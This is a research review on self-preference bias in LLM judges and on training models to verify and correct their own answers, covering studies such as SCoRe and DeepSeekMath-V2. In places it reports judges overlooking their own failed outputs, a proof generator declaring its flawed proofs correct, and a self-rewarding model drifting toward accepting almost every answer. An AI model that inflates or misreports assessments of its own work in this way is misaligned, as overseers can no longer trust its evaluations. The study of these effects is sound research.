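Suppose a strong model compares its own answers with a weaker model's on 100 questions and picks its own 80 times. Its answer is better on 75. It picks its own on 70 of those, and on 10 of the 25 where its answer is worse. So 70 of the 80 choices are correct, and at most 10 are due to bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call the two kinds of choice legitimate and illegitimate self-preference. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, l the share of those on which it picks itself, and i the share of the remaining questions on which it picks itself. Then:

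share of own answers picked − a = (1 − a) × i − a × (1 − l)

In the example, a is 0.75, l is 0.93 and i is 0.4, which gives 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The judge picks its own answer only five percentage points too often, because the 10% of comparisons where it wrongly picks itself are partly offset by the 5% where it misses a win it deserved.

Even the 10 wrong choices may reflect poor judgment rather than favoritism. The judge answered those 25 questions badly, so it may also misjudge other models' answers to them. If researchers replaced its 25 inferior answers with equally inferior ones from another model, and the judge picked 8 of these, only 2 of its original 80 choices would seem to depend on the answer being its own.

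### Recognizing one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another tested self-recognition by asking which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time without training for the task.

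All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but they could compare the models' preferences with each other. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with an average confidence of 0.5, the two add up to more than 1, so the models can't both be right. The sums were above 1 for every pair of models. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders to cancel this effect.

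They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. Training also made the models more confident in their choices. The recognition and preference scores both measure confidence, so a model that becomes more decisive could score higher on both without recognition causing the preference.

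In another test, the prompt stated who had written each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled as their own even when the researchers had swapped the labels. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels change the scores of identical outputs. In one set of ratings, outputs labeled as the judge's own scored nearly 0.6 points higher on average than outputs labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The real source made a difference of less than 0.1. Without labels, the judges showed no significant self-preference after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. But the judges in that experiment rated selections that models had made, which contain no personal style to recognize,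 so the result doesn't show whether judges recognize their own unlabeled text. For code, however, Khullar and colleagues found that labels hardly mattered.

### A preference for familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the judge to recognize anything. They suggested that models prefer text with low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens:

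perplexity = (1 / P(text))^(1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probability of the whole text is 1/64, and its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally probable tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probability.

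The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Most of the six open models they tested preferred answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, four of the six picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that apparent self-preference is a preference for familiar text. However, oasst-pythia-12b strongly preferred low-perplexity answers but slightly underrated its own, which this explanation doesn't predict.

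Wataoka and colleagues also could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference in the study, because they could not obtain its perplexities. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began with a disclaimer that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. People and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

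GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers took the difference, 0.52, as its self-preference score. The same counts can also support a much milder conclusion, because GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 2,012 of 2,238 comparisons (89.9%), only 2.3 percentage points more often than people did (1,960, or 87.6%). A judge that doesn't favor its own answers could also score high on this measure. If people usually prefer answers in GPT-4's style, a judge that relies on style will miss many of the exceptions, no matter who wrote the answers.

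Perplexity seems to explain at most part of judges' preferences in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages and reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which means perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

### How much of the preference is bias

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful self-preference using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with known answers. Harmful self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, which is i in the formula above. Strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were usually right. But when strong judges were wrong on mathematics or multiple-choice questions,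 they preferred their own answers more often than weaker judges did.

Roytburg and colleagues checked how much of this harmful preference is favoritism. They repeated four earlier studies, including this one and that of Panickssery and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. When the judge's answer to a question was worse than the opponent's, they replaced it with answers from other models that had also lost to that opponent. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with these substitutes, leaving 10.4% as a possible preference for the judge's own answers. Half of the experiments no longer gave a statistically significant result.

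The table shows some of the results. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and XSUM is one of the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the judge picked its own inferior answer than a substitute.

| Test | Judge | Inferior answers | Picks its own | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
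| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 32B | 873 | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The average falls so far partly because the older measure counts guessing as self-preference. A judge that chooses at random picks its own inferior answer half the time, about as often as Qwen2.5 0.5B did on AlpacaEval. The remaining bias is zero or negative for many small judges but large for some of the bigger ones, which developers would be more likely to use.

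A substitute can be better than the answer it replaces, because two answers can lose to the same opponent by different margins. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's, so its negative result doesn't prove that it is biased against its own work. When the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but noisier.

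*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and scored 9.25 and 9.375. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Its bias is how often it picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

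Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Some scores are weak evidence of bias because the judge was bad at judging in general. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, recognized a clearly better answer only 51% of the time.

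Subtracting the baseline can't remove a judge's preference for a certain style or length, though Yang and colleagues write that it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge is consistent, exactly one of the two counts as a success. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. If LongCat prefers a style that its own answers have, this measure counts that as self-preference.

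### Grading with yes-or-no criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether grading with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria removes self-preference. Twelve models wrote answers and graded one another on three tests:

- **IFEval:** instructions that a program can check, such as not using commas.
- **LiveCodeBench:** programming problems, where each criterion is whether the program passes a particular test.
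- **HealthBench:** medical conversations, with criteria written by people. Because these have no certain answers, the researchers took a majority vote of five models as the truth.

One way to measure self-preference is to divide a judge's false positive rate on its own outputs by its average false positive rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, but GPT-5 judged that they had passed 128 of them (38.0%). It made this mistake 1.9% of the time for programs by unrelated models, so its ratio is about 20.

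| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Yes-or-no criteria therefore don't remove self-preference, though for most judges it was small. The IFEval figure for GPT-5 comes from only 32 failed criteria and could easily be due to chance. On the same test, self-preference was clearly stronger when judges compared two answers than when they used yes-or-no criteria, and about the same as with those criteria when they gave one overall score. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, which could change the order of closely ranked models.

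GPT-5 writes better programs than most of the other models, so its bugs may be harder to find. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio fell to 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups and to 7.4 in the next. When they included only tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, the ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3. Difficulty explains part of the result, but not most of it.

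This still doesn't establish that GPT-5 favors itself. A model that writes a bug because it misunderstands a line of code may misunderstand that line again when grading it. It would misjudge an identical program by another model too, but other models write that program less often. Testing GPT-5 on substitutes with the same bug, like those of Roytburg and colleagues, would distinguish favoritism from repeated misunderstanding.

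The researchers also tested three possible causes by computing the ratio for different groups of outputs. The rows on length cover all twelve judges, but the other rows cover only the nine open models and so leave out GPT-5.

| Outputs compared | IFEval | HealthBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter of the judge's outputs | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Longest quarter of the judge's outputs | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
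| Quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Judge says it wrote the output | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge says it did not | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Length mattered a lot for programs, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. Among outputs of similar perplexity, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, whereas it would be 1 if perplexity were the whole cause. The researchers couldn't test this well at higher perplexities, where judges had few outputs of their own.

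Self-preference was most clearly linked to self-recognition, as in the 2024 study. On LiveCodeBench, judges were lenient toward programs they recognized as their own and strict toward the rest. But the causation could also be reversed, if judges are more likely to identify a program as their own when it looks correct to them.

### Favoritism within model families

Judges can also favor models related to them. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to overlook a failed test by GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, as one by an unrelated model. GPT-OSS-120B overlooked GPT-5's failures at nine times its usual rate, a higher ratio than for its own failures. Self-recognition can't easily explain that, though the difficulty of finding GPT-5's bugs may contribute. But on HealthBench, the two Llama 4 judges were stricter with each other than with unrelated models.

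*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias among models that describe images. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all twelve models still rated their own captions higher than the other judges' scores would predict.

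Four of the models build on Qwen language models. Of the 12 scores they gave one another, 9 were above average, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5 favored its two successors, which reuse parts of its training data or data from later models in the family. One of them also reuses the component that connects image processing to the language model. Koyama and colleagues suspect this shared material causes the favoritism. They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from different companies, favored each other, but could not determine why because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data.

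Shared mistakes could again explain some of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption of a picture a perfect score, even though it had mistaken wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. If it made the same mistakes when grading, the caption would have looked accurate. Related models may misread the same pictures, as similar verifiers tend to accept each other's wrong solutions.

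### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep a model from grading its own output, but judges related to that model may still favor it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines panels whose judges never score themselves, cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them.

A panel of judges from different model families helps more. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from five families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. Four of the five judges had no connection to GPT-5, so the remaining 4.18 is probably due more to how hard the bugs in its programs are to find than to favoritism. On IFEval, where bias was lower to begin with, no individual reduction was statistically significant. Dropping criteria the judges often disagreed on also reduced self-preference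 on IFEval.

Koyama and colleagues combined five models to grade captions, using weights learned from human ratings. InternVL2.5-8B gave its own captions an adjusted score of 3.03, while the combination gave them 0.34. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone, though it requires running five models.

Yang and colleagues had a single judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three must have been below 20%.

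Having the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes increased it in the same four models. When Roytburg and colleagues added reasoning on MATH500, Qwen2.5 14B's excess preference for its own wrong answers rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points. On IFEval, increasing Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning from its default to low raised its accuracy as a judge from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to 1.56. The ratio can rise while a judge becomes more accurate if its mistakes about other models' outputs fall faster than those about its own.

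## Training models to check their own answers

Models may be bad at checking their own answers partly because they have had little training in it. Developers usually reward a model for solving problems, not for judging solutions correctly. Several groups have trained models to judge or revise answers, and some have trained models on verdicts the models themselves produced.

### Verifiers trained on labeled solutions

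Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the arithmetic test GSM8K and trained verifiers for it. They used GPT-3 models with 6 and 175 billion parameters:

1. Train a solver briefly on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
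3. Train a separate model to predict these labels.

For each new problem, the solver writes 100 solutions and the software returns the one the verifier scores highest. This raised accuracy about as much as making the solver 30 times larger, though it didn't help when there were few training problems.

The smaller verifier could also give a wrong solution a high score. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain such a solution. A large solver with a small verifier did better than a small solver with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

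### Why imitating corrections failed

Training a separate verifier doesn't teach the solver to correct itself. The obvious way to teach it is to train it on examples of successful corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) tries this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and then develops an alternative called SCoRe. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

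| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

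Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the examples corrected the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones. As training on the paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, models learned to leave their answers almost unchanged.

Reinforcement learning on the model's current answers avoids the mismatch, but the model can still stop revising. If only the final answer earns a reward, a model can do just as well by improving its first answer and repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

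1. Reward a right second answer, and penalize the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model then has to earn its reward by revising.
2. Reward both answers, and add a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of α, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. In principle, this could train a model to get its first answer wrong and then correct it, because that earns 1 + α in total, while two right answers earn only 2. On MATH, however, first answers became more accurate.

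On MATH, revision lowered Gemini's accuracy by 11.2 points without training and raised it by 4.4 points after training with SCoRe. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, SCoRe increased the gain from revision for Gemini 1.0 Pro from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mostly because the model fixed more wrong programs.

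Revision also raised accuracy more than voting alone did with the same number of solutions. A majority vote over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4%, while generating 16 answers and 16 revisions before voting raised it by 10.5%. SCoRe needs correct answers during training but not afterward. The researchers trained it for only one round of revision.

### Training on verdicts alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it a better judge, and the reverse. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. To train a model to judge, they repeated these steps:

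1. The model samples several answers to each of a batch of mathematics problems.
2. A program labels each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.
3. The software discards unusable answers and problems that the model never got right. It then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of problems, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.
4. The model judges the selected answers and earns a reward for each correct verdict. It earns nothing for solving problems.

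The table compares this with ordinary training on solving problems. The verdicts are on another model's solutions, and the solving figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, trained to solve | Verdicts, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
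| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the 3B model's worse. But it helped the 7B model's verdicts almost as much as training to judge answers did. The untrained 1.5B model was a very poor judge. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored at least 50%.

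Models trained to judge answers solved problems as well as models trained to solve them, and used 24% to 74% fewer tokens. However, training to solve barely helped the 1.5B model. In a separate test with majority voting on four of the benchmarks, its average accuracy was about 23% before training, 23% after training to solve and 25% after training to judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues think that practice at judging answers teaches a model to notice mistakes while it is still working on a problem. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7B model recovered from these mistakes more often after training to judge than after training to solve. Judging practice might also improve solving because a model may judge an answer by solving the problem again. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward correct solving.

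The training also made the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers more useful. Combining these verdicts with a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and 3.4 on AIME 2025, and left it unchanged on Minerva. The AIME gain amounts to one problem out of 30. The untrained model's verdicts added almost nothing on three of the tests and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on Minerva.

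Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, which were better than the averages from training only to solve problems. All the tests were in mathematics, and results from models this small don't show whether much larger ones would benefit.

### Rewarding honest assessments of proofs

A program can't grade a written proof by comparing final answers, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with human grades in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

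The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the criticisms too, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence of the improvement.

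The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a proof generator. At first, the generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers changed the task so that the generator had to write a proof and then assess it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-criticism

The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from the verifier's score. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that also scores it 0 and correctly explains the fatal error gets a reward of 0.24, while one that scores it 1 gets nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The generator can therefore increase its reward by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

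As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human graders with repeated automatic checks. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed criticisms, or a 1 if no check found a real flaw. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

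The final model both wrote and judged proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its own proof. These results show that a model can learn to judge its own proofs of hard problems well enough to guide a search, but they can't show how much the reward for honest assessment contributed.

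### Training without outside labels

The methods above all use true answers or human grades. A model that trains on answers it has accepted itself gets no new information, so it isn't obvious why it should improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as sharpening. Training shifts probability toward the answers the model rates highest, which helps if those answers tend to be right.

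In the simplest case, an answer's rating is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with the token A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one continuation follows 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Taking the most probable token at each step leads to A, although the most probable complete answer starts with B. If the model samples many answers and trains on the most probable one, it can learn to give the B answer directly.

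A model must generate its top-rated answer before it can train on that answer. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the answer's probability. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand therefore takes on the order of a thousand samples. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can avoid this scaling, but only under further assumptions about the model.

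In one study, researchers trained Phi-3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 sampled answers to each question. Compared with always taking the most probable token, this raised accuracy by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on a logic test and 1.8% on GSM8K. The researchers chose cases where selecting by probability already worked well and reported the best result during training, so typical gains are probably smaller. For some other models, selecting by probability lowered accuracy, in one case because it favored short answers with little reasoning.

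Majority votes can also serve as the rating. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how such training reinforces a model's existing preference. If the most common answer has probability p, a full update changes this to:

new probability = pc / (pc + 1 − p)

Here c is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. With c = 2, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether the answer is right or wrong. In a related test, the researchers rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base for confidence on 25 problems, one at a time. Its most probable answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them.

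On a large set of problems, training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the model's own reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, this collapse came after about 1,000 steps. It happened when training on 512 or more problems, but not on 32 or 128. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to the effect that training on one problem has on the answers to others.

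Repeated training on accepted answers has a different limit. Song and colleagues found that with Qwen-1.5, the generation-verification gap soon closed and the samples became less varied. The gap closed at a similar rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained some of their accuracy by learning to put answers in the required format, rather than through verification.

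Even so, training can reduce the computation needed to benefit from checking. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained on solutions they had checked and accepted usually did better when giving a single answer than the original models did when applying the same check to every new question.

A model that trains on its own verdicts can also earn more reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained this way without safeguards came to accept almost every answer, and its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. He et al. had more success with Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's verdicts became less accurate early in training but then recovered, and it kept solving more puzzles. Checking a Countdown answer requires only simple arithmetic,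 which probably made the model's verdicts harder to exploit.

### Learning to criticize from reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions to avoid this circularity. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both a teacher, which saw the reference solution, and a student, which didn't. Training made the student's verdicts and criticisms more like the teacher's, with an extra reward for correct verdicts. The student practiced on its own criticisms. Simply imitating the teacher's criticisms didn't help, much as imitating corrections had failed before SCoRe.

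The researchers then had Qwen3-8B solve hard problems and revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds, using the trained verifier's criticism. On mathematics problems the model had originally solved in less than a fifth of its attempts, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% using an untrained verifier. On problems it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy roughly doubled but reached only 5.5%. The gains were much larger on science questions the model had originally failed every time, where accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one.

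Both the verdicts and the criticism seem to matter. One test on the easier group of mathematics problems used true labels to decide which answers needed revision. Criticism from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points more than just saying the answer seemed wrong, and training the verifier added another 3.2 points.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained a solver to use criticism, rewarding it when its revised answer was right. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning.

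| Training of the solver | First answer right | Right after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With its own untrained criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's criticism | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement in first answers therefore didn't require the trained verifier, only practice in revising with rewards based on the true answers.

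### The outside information behind each success

None of the trained models needs a true answer once training is over, but most depended on one earlier.

| Work | Outside information used in training |
|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Written solutions and true final answers |
| Kumar and colleagues (SCoRe) | True final answers, or tests for programs |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | True final answers, used to label the model's own |
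| Shao and colleagues (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Expert grades for proofs and for criticisms of proofs |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions for the verifier, true final answers for the solver |
| Huang, Block and colleagues | No labels in the training data |
| He and colleagues, Countdown | No labels for the reward, but each puzzle states its rules and target |

Even training without labels may need some true answers to determine when to stop. In the majority-vote experiments, the model's own reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, so the collapse could not be detected from the reward alone.
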